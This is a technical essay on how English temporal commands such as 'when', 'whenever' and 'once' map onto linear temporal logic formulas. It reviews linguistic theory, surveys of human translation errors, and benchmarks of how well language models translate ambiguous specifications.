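Hall and Caponigro (2010), in *On the semantics of temporal when-clauses*, treat "when Bill left" as a phrase that refers to a time, like "the time Bill left". If Bill left more than once, it refers to all of those times taken together. On this account, "when the bell rings" has the same form whether the speaker expects one ring or twenty, so the listener has to infer the number from the situation. A host waiting for one dinner guest probably means one ring, while the same words in a robot's standing instructions probably cover every ring.

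With other "when" clauses, any one occasion is enough. Hall and Caponigro's example is "Call me when you have a moment", which means to call at some free moment, not at every free moment. They compare such clauses with plurals like "dogs", drawing on work by Carlson (1977) and Chierchia (1998) on how nouns refer to kinds. "Dogs bark" is about dogs in general, while "dogs are barking" is about some dogs. Similarly, "when you have a moment" can refer to some moments of a familiar kind.

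The formula for the call is F(free ∧ call), which is satisfied by a call at any free moment. A first-occasion formula, (¬free) W (free ∧ call), would require a call at the first free moment. The trace {free}, {free, call}, then { } forever satisfies only the any-occasion formula, because the listener calls only at the second free moment.

This distinction almost disappears in the bell example. F(bell ∧ F kitchen) requires a visit after some ring. Because a visit that follows any ring also follows the first, the formula is equivalent to (¬bell) U (bell ∧ F kitchen), which is the first-ring reading with strong until.

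None of these formulas sets a deadline for the robot, because F allows any delay. Hall and Caponigro argue that "when" doesn't settle the timing either. An article written "when Jacob lived in London" was written during his time there, whereas in "I saw Mary when I walked in the room" the walking comes first. They attribute the difference to the verbs and to an unspoken preposition. If the robot must go at once, the translator has to replace F kitchen with a stricter formula, such as X kitchen or one with an STL deadline.

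### What do "always", "if" and "whenever" add?

The word "always" usually rules out the episodic (one-time) reading. Yang (2022) argues in conference slides on conditionals that adverbs such as "usually" need a "when" or "if" clause that describes more than one event. "Always" is the same kind of adverb, so "When the bell rings, always go to the kitchen" makes sense only if the bell can ring more than once.

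In *Adverbs of quantification* (1975), the philosopher David Lewis argues that it is too simple to read "always" as "at all times" and "sometimes" as "at some times". LTL's G and F have these simple meanings, except that they ignore the past. One of Lewis's objections is that the times need not be moments. "The fog usually lifts before noon here" is about most days, and it is hard to say what it would mean for the fog to lift before noon at a single moment.

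"Always lock the door before midnight" raises the same problem for a robot. It calls for one locking each night, but G applies to every step, so the formula needs an event that marks the start of each evening:

G(dusk → ((¬midnight) U (lock ∧ ¬midnight)))

Lewis's paper also changed how linguists treat "if". Kratzer (2021) recounts in *David Lewis and his place in the history of formal semantics* how Lewis's paper inspired the view that "if" introduces a clause restricting a word such as "always" to certain cases, and does not join two sentences. On this view, "Always, if the bell rings, go to the kitchen" means that the robot must go whenever the bell rings.

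Treating the if-clause as a restriction on "always" gives the same formula as using LTL's arrow, G(bell → F kitchen). But "Sometimes, if the bell rings, the robot goes to the kitchen" is F(bell ∧ F kitchen) under restriction, while the arrow gives F(bell → F kitchen), which is true if the bell is silent at even one step. Translating "if" as → therefore works under G but gives a nearly empty requirement under F.

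Lewis's approach treats an "if" sentence with no adverb as containing a silent "always", as von Fintel (1998) explains. On that view, "If the bell rings, go to the kitchen" translates to G(bell → F kitchen). People who translate by hand are known to leave out the outer G, which is easy to miss because bell → F kitchen looks like a word-for-word translation. The formula without G does fit a slightly different command, "If the bell is ringing, go to the kitchen", whose condition concerns only the present moment.

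An "if" can also test the whole trace once. One of the experts' sentences from Cosler and colleagues requires c to hold infinitely often if every a is eventually followed by a b. The natural formula is G(a → F b) → G F c. Adding another G in front would make the requirement stricter. On the trace "{a}, then { } for ever", no b follows the a at step 0, so the condition fails and the original formula is true. But from step 1 onward there are no more a's, so the condition holds. Since c never holds, the version with the extra G is false.

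"Whenever" is the clearest single word for saying that a command applies at every ring, but it also has a one-time use. Gordon gives the example "Whenever Tom commits that fix I must merge", where the speaker expects one commit at an unknown time. This exception causes little harm in practice because, if an event can happen only once, "every time" and "the first time" describe the same traces. G(commit → F merge) and (¬commit) W (commit ∧ F merge) are then equivalent. If the sentence also asserts that Tom will commit the fix, the second formula needs U instead of W.

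"Each time" and "every time" both favour G, but they may differ in which occasions they cover. Knowlton and Schwarz (2024) note that "every martini needs an olive" can be a claim about martinis in general, while "each martini needs an olive" is harder to read that way. Their examples concern nouns, but if the contrast also holds for "time", "each time the bell rings" suits a limited set of rings, such as those during tonight's party. The command can then be written as (bell → F kitchen) W end, which stops applying when the party ends.

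"The next time the bell rings" normally excludes a ring that is already under way. The first-ring formula does not, because it accepts a bell at step 0. To skip the current ring, the formula has to wait for silence:

bell W (¬bell ∧ ((¬bell) W (bell ∧ F kitchen)))

On the trace "{bell, kitchen}, { }, {bell}, then { } forever", the robot is in the kitchen during the current ring but never returns after the next one, so the first-ring formula is true and the next-ring formula is false.

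### One visit for many rings

G(bell → F kitchen) requires a kitchen visit after every ring, but not a different visit for each. The trace "{bell}, { }, {bell}, {kitchen}, then { } forever" satisfies it with two rings and one visit. One visit after the last ring would also be enough for a hundred rings.

In "Every request r is eventually followed by a grant g", the word "every" ranges over requests. The temporal operator G ranges over time steps instead, so one grant can serve any number of requests. Cosler and colleagues do not mention this difference in their prompt for language models, which explains "every" as "at every point in time".

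"Every time" seems to require more in English. Larson (2024), *Quantification, matching and events*, analyzes it as pairing each event of one kind with its own event of another kind, so "Every time a star dies, a star is born" implies at least as many births as deaths. But the totals may not be enough. Larson discusses a year in which John turns on the heat 11 times and the air conditioning 12 times. He turns on the air conditioning at least as many times as the heat, but it doesn't seem true that every time he turns on the heat, he turns on the air conditioning. The two events need some further connection.

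LTL formulas such as G(bell → F kitchen) don't require the bell to cause the robot's trip to the kitchen. A robot that goes there every hour, whether or not the bell rings, satisfies the formula.

Whether one response is enough for several events depends on the command. If a visitor rings twice before the robot reaches the door, one trip is enough. But "Every time a guest arrives, bring a glass of water" calls for ten glasses if ten guests arrive. The formula G(guest → F glass) doesn't require this, because it is satisfied if the robot brings one glass after the tenth guest arrives.

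#### Why LTL can't count the rings

"A separate visit for each ring" requires that every ring can be matched with its own later visit. No LTL formula expresses this, because the Büchi automaton for any formula has finitely many states and so cannot keep track of an unlimited number of waiting rings.

Suppose an automaton with m states accepts exactly the right traces. Consider a trace with m separate rings, followed by m separate visits and then nothing.

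1. The automaton accepts this trace, because there are enough visits.
2. Look at its state before the first ring and after each of the m rings. That makes m + 1 moments and only m possible states, so the automaton is in the same state at two of these moments.
3. Now repeat the part of the trace between those two moments. The automaton ends up in the same state as before, and the rest of its run is unchanged.
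4. It therefore accepts a trace with more than m rings and only m visits, which it should have rejected.

"Usually go to the kitchen when the bell rings" fails for a similar reason, because "usually" compares the number of answered rings with the number of ignored ones.

A fixed limit on the number of waiting rings brings the requirement back within reach. The simplest case is a bell that never rings again before the robot has come. Let "ring" mean that the bell starts ringing at this step and "enter" that the robot enters the kitchen at this step:

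G(ring → X((¬ring) W enter)) → G(ring → X F enter)

The left side of the formula states that the bell does not ring again until the robot has entered, and the right side requires the robot to enter after each ring. If both hold, no two rings share an entry. The weakness is that if a visitor rings twice before the robot enters, the left side is false, and the formula then holds even if the robot never answers anyone.

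Another solution is to count outside the logic. A small program can add one for each ring, subtract one for each entry without going below zero, and supply an atomic proposition "pending" that is true while the count is above zero. The formula G F ¬pending then requires the robot to clear the backlog infinitely often. This is a little too strict if the bell never stops, because a new ring can arrive at the same step as each visit. Every ring then gets its own visit, but the count never returns to zero.

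### The senses of "once"

Lewis lists "once" in brackets beside "sometimes" and "occasionally". He remarks that the bracketed words differ in ways he will not consider, but these differences matter a good deal for commands.

Before a clause, "once" is close to "when" or "as soon as". "Once the bell rings, go to the kitchen" has the same readings as the command with "when", although it leans towards the first ring. After a verb phrase, "once" counts: "Go to the kitchen once" asks for one visit. That can mean at least one or exactly one, and "at most once" gives a third formula. With v for "the robot is in the kitchen", they are:

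- At least once: F v
- At most once: G(v → X G ¬v)
- Exactly once: (¬v) U (v ∧ X G ¬v)

"Exactly once" is equivalent to the other two together. It needs the X because G includes the current step. Gordon quotes two formulas that omit the X, (¬red) U (red ∧ G ¬red) and ((¬red) U red) ∧ G(red → G ¬red), both meant to say that a red light is on in exactly one state. Each requires the light to be on and off at the same step, so no trace satisfies either. A satisfiability checker would catch the mistake.

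The formula for "exactly once" counts steps, as the sentence about the red light asks it to. Visits are different, because a robot that spends two steps in the kitchen has still made only one visit. To count an unbroken stay as one visit, the formula must let v continue for a while:

(¬v) U (v ∧ (v W (G ¬v)))

| Trace | At least once | At most once | Exactly once | One unbroken visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
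| No visit: { } for ever | false | true | false | false |
| One step in the kitchen: {v}, then { } for ever | true | true | true | true |
| Two steps in a row: {v}, {v}, then { } for ever | true | false | false | true |
| Two separate visits: {v}, { }, {v}, then { } for ever | true | false | false | false |

The W also allows the robot to enter the kitchen and never leave. Replacing it with U requires the visit to end. Alternatively, the translator can keep the shorter formula and define v as "the robot enters the kitchen at this step". Under this definition, a robot that starts in the kitchen has to leave and come in again.

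#### Once per ring or once in total?

"When the bell rings, visit the kitchen once" combines both problems. Placing the formula for "exactly once" under G looks like the obvious way to say "once per ring":

G(bell → ((¬v) U (v ∧ X G ¬v)))

The formula fails on the trace {bell}, {v}, {bell}, {v}, then { } forever, where the robot makes one visit after each ring. The trace has two visits after the first ring, and the formula allows only one from that point on. To satisfy the formula, the robot would have to ignore every ring except the last. If the bell keeps ringing forever, there is no last ring and the formula is impossible to satisfy.

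The count has to stop at the next ring:

G(bell → X((¬v ∧ ¬bell) U (v ∧ ¬bell ∧ X((¬v) W bell))))

After each ring, the robot visits once, for a single step, and then stays away until the bell rings again. Like the formula for the well-behaved bell, this one is meant for cases where the next ring comes after the visit, but unlike that formula, it is false if a second ring comes too early. For one visit in total, the first-ring form replaces G, giving (¬bell) W (bell ∧ ((¬v) U (v ∧ X G ¬v))).

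#### "Once a happened, b won't happen again"

This sentence is one of five that Cosler and colleagues could not get their tool to translate within three attempts, so they translated it by hand. The expert who wrote the sentence gave G(a → X G ¬b) as the reference formula. Here "once" means "after", and the X delays the ban on b until the step after a, so b can happen at the same step as a.

The outer G suggests the every-time reading, but in this case it makes no difference whether the sentence is about every a or only the first. A ban that starts at the first a lasts for ever, so later occurrences of a have nothing to add:

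G(a → X G ¬b) ≡ (¬a) W (a ∧ X G ¬b)

The same holds for any permanent response, such as "when the alarm sounds, shut the door for good". Dropping the outer G still changes the meaning. The formula a → X G ¬b applies only to an a at step 0, so the trace "{ }, {a}, {b}, then { } forever" satisfies it but violates the reference formula.

The reference formula does not represent "again", which presupposes that b has happened before. The formula is false on the trace "{a}, {b}, then { } forever", where b happens only once, after a. A reader who takes "again" literally could say that b has not happened again.

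## What do people get wrong when they translate by hand?

When people translate English into LTL by hand, their most common mistake is leaving out "always". Greenman and colleagues found this in surveys of students and researchers. Linguistics may explain many of the omissions, although the evidence is weaker than it first looks.

### Four rounds of surveys

The surveys used three tasks. Participants translated LTL into English, translated English into LTL, or judged whether a trace satisfied a formula.

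In round 1, 90 students on a university logic course answered questions and wrote new ones for each other. This round was for finding likely mistakes, and the trace task came only after it. Round 2 had 57 students from the next year's course. Round 3 had 29 researchers, all with some LTL experience, 22 of whom worked at least partly in formal methods. In round 4, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud as they answered.

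Translating English into LTL produced the most errors, with 47% of answers wrong in round 2, 28% in round 3 and 47% in round 4. For translating LTL into English, the error rates were 23%, 15% and 24%.

Participants in these three rounds translated sentences from a set of five, shortened here. (Round 4 replaced the lights with parts of a locomotive, and each researcher in round 3 translated only two sentences.)

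| | Sentence | Intended formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whenever red is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after | G(red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red)) |
| 2 | Red is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first | (¬red) U (red ∧ X G ¬red) |
| 3 | Red cannot stay on for three states in a row | G ¬(red ∧ X red ∧ X X red) |
| 4 | Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | G(red → F blue) |
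| 5 | Red is on for zero or more states, then goes off and stays off | red U (G ¬red) |

In rounds 2 and 4, software accepted any formula equivalent to the intended one. Two of the researchers then developed a set of labels for the wrong answers. In a final test on 28 formulas, their agreement was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The table gives the number of English-to-LTL answers with each label, and some answers have more than one.

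| Label | What went wrong | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit G | G left out or added | 47 | 7 | 10 |
| Other Implicit | Some other requirement left out | 30 | 4 | 8 |
| Bad State Quantification | F, G or U misused or swapped | 22 | 1 | 2 |
| Reasonable Variant | Correct for an unintended reading | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad State Index | Right condition, wrong step | 11 | 3 | 3 |
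| Implicit F | F left out or added | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Bad Prop | Wrong connective or proposition | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Unlabeled | Too convoluted or unclear to label | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Precedence | Correct apart from missing brackets | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak U | U confused with W | 2 | 0 | 0 |

### The labels that concern scope

Only two answers were wrong purely because of missing brackets. The example for this label is x ∧ y → z in place of (x ∧ y) → z. Under Jackson's order of precedence the two are the same formula, so whether this is a mistake depends on the parser.

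Scope errors are spread across different labels, so the low count doesn't show that they are rare. Formulas with misplaced brackets go under "Unlabeled", because classifying them would mean guessing what the writer meant. Other scope errors count as "Bad State Index", such as writing (x U y) ∧ F z instead of x U (y ∧ F z). Moving F z outside the "until" allows z to happen only before y. For example, the trace {x, z}, {y}, then { } forever satisfies only the mistaken formula.

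The label Reasonable Variant covers answers that reflect real ambiguity in the English. "Blue will turn on" was meant as F blue, but some participants wrote (¬blue) ∧ F blue, which requires blue to start off. Greenman and colleagues called this reading quite reasonable and reworded some sentences after round 2. The label's share of answers then fell from 6% to 2% and then to zero.

Rewording did not stop people from leaving out "always" (G). This error, called Implicit G, appeared in about 16% of answers in round 2, 12% in round 3 and 18% in round 4. In each round, every sentence had at least one answer with a missing G. The missing G sometimes belonged at the front of the formula and sometimes around a smaller part, as when someone writes G(x → y) for G(x → G y).

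People also added operators they didn't need. A common mistake was to write (G red) U (¬red) when they probably meant red U (¬red). The first formula is satisfiable, although Greenman and colleagues say it isn't. It is true whenever red is off at step 0, because U then places no condition on its left side. If red is on at step 0, the formula is false, because it requires red to stay on forever and also to go off.

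A subtler error in translating sentence 2 was F(red ∧ X G ¬red). This formula requires red to be on at some step and off at every later step, but it does not constrain earlier steps, so the trace "{red}, { }, {red}, then { } for ever" satisfies it with two red states. The formula would be correct if F always picked out the first red state, as its writers seem to have expected. Twelve students in round 2, three in round 4 and two formal-methods researchers made this error.

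Four students in round 2 split sentence 2 into two halves, ((¬red) U red) ∧ F(red → X G ¬red). Greenman and colleagues explain that the two halves can refer to different red states. The formula is even weaker than that, because the implication in the second half is true at any step where red is off, so a light that blinks forever satisfies the formula.

### Later surveys and the LTL Tutor

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), reported five more surveys. Three covered both finite and infinite traces and went to two classes at a British university and to researchers at a symposium on finite-trace logics. The other two went to American students on an embedded-systems course, before and after their lecture on LTL.

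| Respondents | Wrong when describing a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 22 British students, 2023 | 16% | 21% |
| 18 British students, 2024 | 16% | 25% |
| 24 symposium researchers | 20% | 34% |
| 31 American students, before the lecture | 48% | 66% |
| 24 American students, after the lecture | 39% | 63% |

The questions differed between surveys, so the rows can't be compared directly, but writing was harder than describing in every row. The researchers also had little time, because they first received the survey in a 15-minute slot at the symposium.

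Among the American students, Implicit G was again the most common label for written formulas, with 23 answers in each survey. It was less common in the finite-trace surveys, with 14 answers across all three. This may be due more to the questions than to the respondents, because several questions were about counting or particular states.

The 2024 labels separate some errors that the earlier ones grouped together. "Implicit Prefix" covers the mistaken formula for "exactly one state", which appeared in 24 answers from 14 people. "Spreading X" describes the belief that X X X red covers several steps instead of one. Eleven answers to sentence 3 were G ¬(X X X red), which bans red from step 3 onwards.

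"Trace-Split U", the error behind F(blue) U F(blue), also appeared in answers to sentence 5. With a green light in place of the red one, two students wrote (G green) U (G ¬green). In LTL, this is equivalent to G ¬green, meaning green is never on, because the left-hand G applies through the end of the trace, not just up to the "until". The formula sounds right when read aloud as "always green until always not green".

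*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor, based on these labels, that sets multiple-choice questions. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, and 530 answers (23%) were wrong. Implicit G accounted for 29% of the wrong answers, Other Implicit for 24% and Bad State Quantification for 19%.

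These shares are weaker evidence about free translation than the surveys are, because they combine translation questions with trace questions and learners could make only the mistakes offered as answer choices. The tutor also gives learners more questions on whatever they have recently got wrong. Some of its English, which software generates from formulas, is hard to follow, as in "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds".

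The tutor also can't show how often people give G too small a scope. It generates wrong answers by changing a correct formula in ways that match known mistakes. One change regroups a chain of two-place operators, but none turns G(a → F b) into (G a) → (F b), the formula a writer produces by dropping the brackets. Prasad and colleagues give that change as an example of a random edit, a kind they consider very unlikely to match learners' real difficulties.

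### Gordon's linguistic explanation

Gordon (2025) re-examined the wrong English-to-LTL answers from rounds 3 and 4, which used the clearer wording, to see whether each could come from something that English speakers leave unsaid. For example, "The robot opened the door and rang the bell" suggests that the door came first, but "and" in LTL doesn't specify an order. An English speaker can cancel this suggestion, which linguists call an implicature, by adding "though not in that order".

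By his count, these factors could explain 12 of the students' 25 mistakes and 12 of the researchers' 15. He sorted them into four categories, and some answers fell into more than one.

| Category | What is confused | A participant's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual | Whether a statement holds every time or once | red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red), for sentence 1 |
| Conjunction buttressing | Whether "and" means "and then" | (¬red) U (red ∧ G ¬red), for sentence 2 |
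| Implication buttressing | Whether the "then" part of a conditional comes later | ((¬red) U red) ∧ G(red → G ¬red), for sentence 2 |
| Narrative time | Whether the current moment moves forward as the sentence goes on | F red → X(¬red ∧ X red), for sentence 1 |

The habitual category is by far the largest, with 10 mistakes by students and 8 by researchers. The example in the table is missing just the outer G, so it restricts the light only if red is on at step 0.

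The two supporting formulas are the unsatisfiable ones discussed under "exactly once", which lack an X operator. Gordon suggests that the writers expected the logic to advance a time step automatically, as English often does. He found three mistakes of the "and" kind, all by researchers, and two of the "if" kind, both by students.

Whoever wrote the narrative-time formula seems to have expected "the next step" to mean the step after red comes on, but in LTL it means step 1. If red first comes on at step 3 and then alternates properly, sentence 1 is true but the formula is false, because red is not on at step 2. The formula also lacks an outer G, so Gordon counted it as habitual too.

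The researchers' total is less certain than the students'. Gordon's table lists four researcher mistakes for sentence 5 but only two category labels, and each mistake should have at least one. Either two labels are missing, or the total should be closer to 10 than 12.

### Did they misread the logic or the English?

A translator may omit G for at least two reasons. They may have taken the sentence to describe a single occasion and translated that meaning correctly, or they may have understood that it meant "every time" but thought the formula already covered that.

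One researcher's answer fits the first explanation well. Greenman and colleagues labelled it a Reasonable Variant because it correctly translated a one-time reading of a habitual sentence. Most of the other omissions are harder to explain this way. Of the 18 mistakes in the habitual category, 7 were in sentences 1 and 4, which begin with "whenever". That word can refer to a single occasion, as in the earlier example about Tom's fix, but this reading is unlikely for a light. Another 4 were in sentence 5, which explicitly says that red "remains off".

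The other two tasks show that people also misread formulas when there is no English sentence to misinterpret. Given red → X X X red, which applies only at step 0, some participants described a rule for every step. Eight of the 57 students in round 2 did this, as did 4 of the 11 in round 4 and 4 of the 29 researchers, only about 17 of whom would have seen this formula. In the trace task, 29 answers in round 2 and 9 in round 4 treated U as W.

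English may still cause some of these errors. The students in rounds 2 and 4 used a notation that writes U as "until", and some read p U q as requiring p to stop when q happens. In their 2026 talk *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues gave the sentence "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". Most listeners would infer that the motor then stops, but U doesn't require that.

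Writing the operator X as "after" caused a similar problem. In English, "after" joins two events, so a student wrote "Red after (not Red)". The tool silently inserted "and" between "Red" and "after", which made a valid formula with the wrong meaning. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state" for round 4, and the maintainers of the language agreed to stop inserting "and" between words on the same line.

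Gordon's counts support an explanation between the two. He recorded whether each mistake left out an implied meaning that belonged in the formula or added one that did not. All 12 student mistakes and 11 of the 12 by researchers were omissions. This suggests that people usually understood the sentence as intended but left out of the formula what they would leave unsaid in English. The unsatisfiable formulas also support this explanation. Every reading of "red is on in exactly one state" can be satisfied, so the people who wrote those formulas can't have been correctly translating a different reading.

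The reanalysis can't show how often this happens. Gordon looked only at wrong answers and coded them alone, though he reviewed them again several weeks later. He coded every answer that already had the Implicit G label as "habitual", so for nearly all of that category he suggests a possible cause of a known error but doesn't test it independently. He worked from the paper and its public dataset, and notes that some of the mistakes may have been random slips.

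Greenman and colleagues mention that some participants were not native English speakers but don't say how many. Gordon points out that implicatures are among the hardest parts of a second language to learn. Some of these mistakes may therefore come from unfamiliarity with English.

### What this means for checking a machine's formula

If a language model translates a command, a person may have to approve the result. Gordon expects people to have the same difficulties reviewing formulas as they have writing them. In the surveys, though, people made fewer mistakes turning formulas into English than writing formulas, but even the symposium researchers got one description in five wrong.

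The larger problem is that people tend to overlook a missing G ("always") when they read formulas as well as when they write them. Suppose a model translates "whenever the bell rings, go to the kitchen" as bell → F kitchen, which checks for the bell only at step 0. A reviewer who reads the formula as a rule for every step will see nothing wrong with it, and the robot can then ignore every later ring.

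An experiment with regular expressions, which describe patterns of text, also suggests that inspection is a weak check. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026), Prasad, Austen and colleagues asked 50 people to choose the correct expression from several candidates or answer that none was correct. In one problem, only 22% chose the right expression. In another, all the candidates were wrong, and only 26% said so. None of the 13 participants who said they used regular expressions regularly got both problems right. The expressions in the second problem were much longer than a typical LTL command, but those in the first had fewer than 20 characters each.

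## Which readings do neural and language-model translators confuse?

The clearest evidence is that when a language model has to give both readings of an ambiguous sentence, it often gives only one or merges the two into a single formula. For nesting, negation, grouping and recurrence, the evidence is mostly single examples, because studies of machine translation rarely count scope errors separately. One exception is the small ChatGPT test on "while avoiding A", which classed two formulas as scope errors.

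### nl2spec's first attempts

In 2023, Cosler and colleagues collected 36 sentences from experts, who expected them to be hard for a neural translator. For each sentence, their tool queried a language model three times and displayed the formula that the model returned most often.

| System | Correct at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| NL2LTL, an earlier tool, with the Rasa language software | 1 of 36 |
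| A fine-tuned T5 model | 2 of 36 |
| nl2spec with Bloom | 5 of 36 |
| nl2spec with Codex | 16 of 36 |
| nl2spec with Codex and four of the 36 sentences in the prompt | 21 of 36 |

The improvement in the last row is smaller than it looks. The test still included the four sentences whose formulas were in the prompt, and the tool had failed on three of them before. If it got all four right the second time, it correctly translated 17 of the other 32, up from 15.

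At least 9 of the sentences were ambiguous, and only the expert's meaning counted as correct, so some of Codex's 20 failures may be other readings that the English allows. Cosler and colleagues don't say how many. They discuss three first translations that needed repair, and none is a genuine scope error. One regroups "a holds until b holds or always a holds" without changing its meaning.

In the second, the tool used the wrong connective. It translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a ∧ b) instead of G(a → b), which has the same tree shape. Under the tool's formula, a robot told to have the light on whenever the bell rings would have to keep the bell ringing forever. Cosler and colleagues repaired the formula by changing the translation of "b holds as well" to "→ b". The model had probably treated "as well" as "and", its meaning in "a holds, and b holds as well".

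The third error comes from the ambiguous phrase "b must hold in the next two steps". The table gives four possible translations. On each trace, a is true only at step 0, so only that step matters.

| Trace | b ∨ X b (expert) | X X b (tool) | X b ∨ X X b | X b ∧ X X b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, then { } for ever | true | false | false | false |
| {a}, {b}, then { } for ever | true | false | true | false |
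| {a}, { }, {b}, then { } for ever | false | true | true | false |
| {a}, {b}, {b}, then { } for ever | true | true | true | true |

Neither the expert's formula nor the tool's implies the other. Neither matches the last column, where b holds at both of the following steps, though that is a natural reading of the English.

Codex correctly translated "Whenever a is enabled, b is enabled three steps later", which needs one X for each step. The same rule produces X X b for "in the next two steps". People who make the "Spreading X" error from the student surveys, which is to believe that a row of X's covers several steps, might also write X X b here, intending it to cover both steps.

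### Error counts that mix scope with other mistakes

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six language models 15 requirements from public software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times in separate sessions, which produced 450 formulas. Newcomb and Ochoa checked the formulas by hand, and their accuracy tables imply that about 115 were wrong. They then counted errors of nine kinds, and a formula could contain more than one kind.

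| Error | Count | Could include scope errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the requirement left out | 32 | no |
| Badly formulated proposition | 29 | no |
| Formula can be true when the requirement is violated | 23 | yes |
| Expected temporal operator missing | 18 | yes |
| Proposition defined but not used | 12 | no |
| Proposition written in the negative | 8 | no |
| Implication that the requirement doesn't support | 7 | yes |
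| Operator used incorrectly | 6 | yes |
| Wrong syntax | 2 | no |

Newcomb and Ochoa have no category for scope, so the right-hand column is a judgement based on the descriptions. By that judgement, between 0 and 54 of the 137 errors concern scope.

The requirement with the worst results allows a manual override except during two conditions, called EMCON and HERO. Only 5 of its 30 translations were correct. GPT-5 mini wrote

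G((auto ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) → X override)

where "auto" means that an automatic mode is active and "override" that a manual override is permitted. The formula says when the override must be permitted, but it doesn't forbid it at any other time. If "auto", "emcon" and "override" are all true for ever, the left side of the arrow is always false, so the formula is true even though the requirement is violated. A ban needs the arrow to point the other way, as in G(override → (¬emcon ∧ ¬hero)). The models often made this mistake, but it is a plain mistranslation, since the English doesn't allow the reversed reading.

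#### GPT-5.4 and formula skeletons

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, come closer to measuring structure. They score translations into STL in two ways. One score requires the whole formula to match the reference formula. The other compares only the skeleton, meaning the operators and their arrangement, and ignores numbers and the content of the propositions. Subtracting one from the other gives this breakdown for GPT-5.4:

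| Test | Whole formula correct | Only details wrong | Skeleton wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-Bench, English | 22% | 2% | 76% |
| STL-Bench, Chinese | 19% | 1% | 80% |
| DeepSTL | 51.5% | 0.7% | 47.8% |

STL-Bench is a set of engineering requirements that Ye and colleagues built themselves, and DeepSTL is an older dataset.

Nearly every failure involves the skeleton, but not necessarily scope. A skeleton also fails to match if it has a wrong operator or an extra condition, if the output isn't in the required format, or if a correct formula is arranged differently from the reference. When people checked 100 of the English translations by meaning, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was 53%, compared with 26% for automatic matching on the full test, and DeepSeek-V4's was 50%, compared with 31%. GPT-5.4 wasn't part of that check, so its 76% may include many correct formulas.

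Ye and colleagues summarise the commercial models' failures as invented operators, mishandled number conversions and confused signals, none of which is a scope error. Conversion mistakes alone should leave the skeleton intact, yet only 1–2% of GPT-5.4's formulas had a correct skeleton with wrong details. Either most conversion mistakes occurred alongside structural ones, or many formatting failures also lowered the skeleton score. Ye and colleagues describe this score as a test of whether the output follows the required format.

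DeepSTL, a neural translator from 2022, got the skeleton right 29% of the time and the whole formula right 20% of the time on the dataset named after it. Almost a third of its formulas with a correct skeleton therefore had a wrong detail, compared with about 1% of GPT-5.4's.

### When a model gives one reading instead of two

Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, tested whether models could give both readings of an ambiguous sentence. They used alternating-time temporal logic (ATL and its extension ATL*), in which ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ means that the agents in group A have a strategy that makes φ true whatever the other agents do.

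Two experts wrote 1,100 sentences with their formulas. The test set had 218 of these, and 31 of them had two reference formulas. One of the dataset's examples is "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area":

- Singly: ⟨⟨Rover1⟩⟩ G ¬hazard1 ∧ ⟨⟨Rover2⟩⟩ G ¬hazard2 ∧ ⟨⟨Rover3⟩⟩ G ¬hazard3
- Jointly: ⟨⟨Rover1, Rover2, Rover3⟩⟩ G ¬hazard

The readings differ in whether each rover has its own strategy or the rovers need a common one. Suppose a gate opens only when two rovers push it together. The pair can guarantee that the gate opens, written ⟨⟨R1, R2⟩⟩ F open, but neither rover can guarantee it alone. If each rover could guarantee it alone, the pair could too, so the "singly" reading is stricter for a shared goal.

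The temporal operator is in the same place in both readings, so the results concern whether agents act singly or jointly. They can't show whether a model would confuse G F with F G or misplace "not" around "until".

The prompt included an instruction to write every admissible reading on its own line and a worked example with two readings. A translation counted as correct only if it contained both readings. The commercial models in the table received only worked examples, while the four smaller models were also fine-tuned on part of the dataset.

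| Model | 187 sentences with one reading | 31 sentences with two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Qwen-Coder-7B, fine-tuned | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Qwen-3B, fine-tuned | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 0.85 | 0.27 |

All six models did worse on the sentences with two readings. Most often, they merged the readings into one formula or returned only one of them. Aruta and colleagues don't count these two failures separately, although they have different consequences. When a model returns only one reading, the user can't see that there was another. If it instead joins the readings with "and", and one implies the other, the formula is equivalent to the stricter reading, which can be safe to follow.

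Each score is based on only 31 sentences, so its margin of error is about 17 points either way. GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-4.1 is three sentences, and Aruta and colleagues don't use the scores to rank the models. Mistral-7B's drop from 0.85 to 0.27 is far too large to be noise, while GPT-5.4's drop is only just outside the margin.

The scoring may also penalize translators too heavily for returning one reading. In the rover sentence, "every" and "it" pick out one rover at a time, so many English speakers may not find the joint reading. A fairer test would be "The rovers can guarantee that they will never enter a hazardous area."

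#### How far the scores depend on the judge

The scores also depend on which language model graded the translations. If a translation didn't match the reference exactly, six models judged whether it had the same meaning. Aruta and colleagues compared the models' judgments with those of two human experts on 598 translations, a sample weighted towards cases where the models disagreed. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with the experts on 82% of these translations, GPT-5.4 on 57% and GPT-5.2 on 51%.

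The stricter judges often rejected a translation because it used "patient_discharged" where the reference had "discharged". According to Aruta and colleagues, this is why the commercial models score close to zero on the 31 sentences under the strictest judges. The table uses Llama's verdicts, so GPT-5.4's 0.68 is a reasonable estimate, but another judge would have given a very different score.

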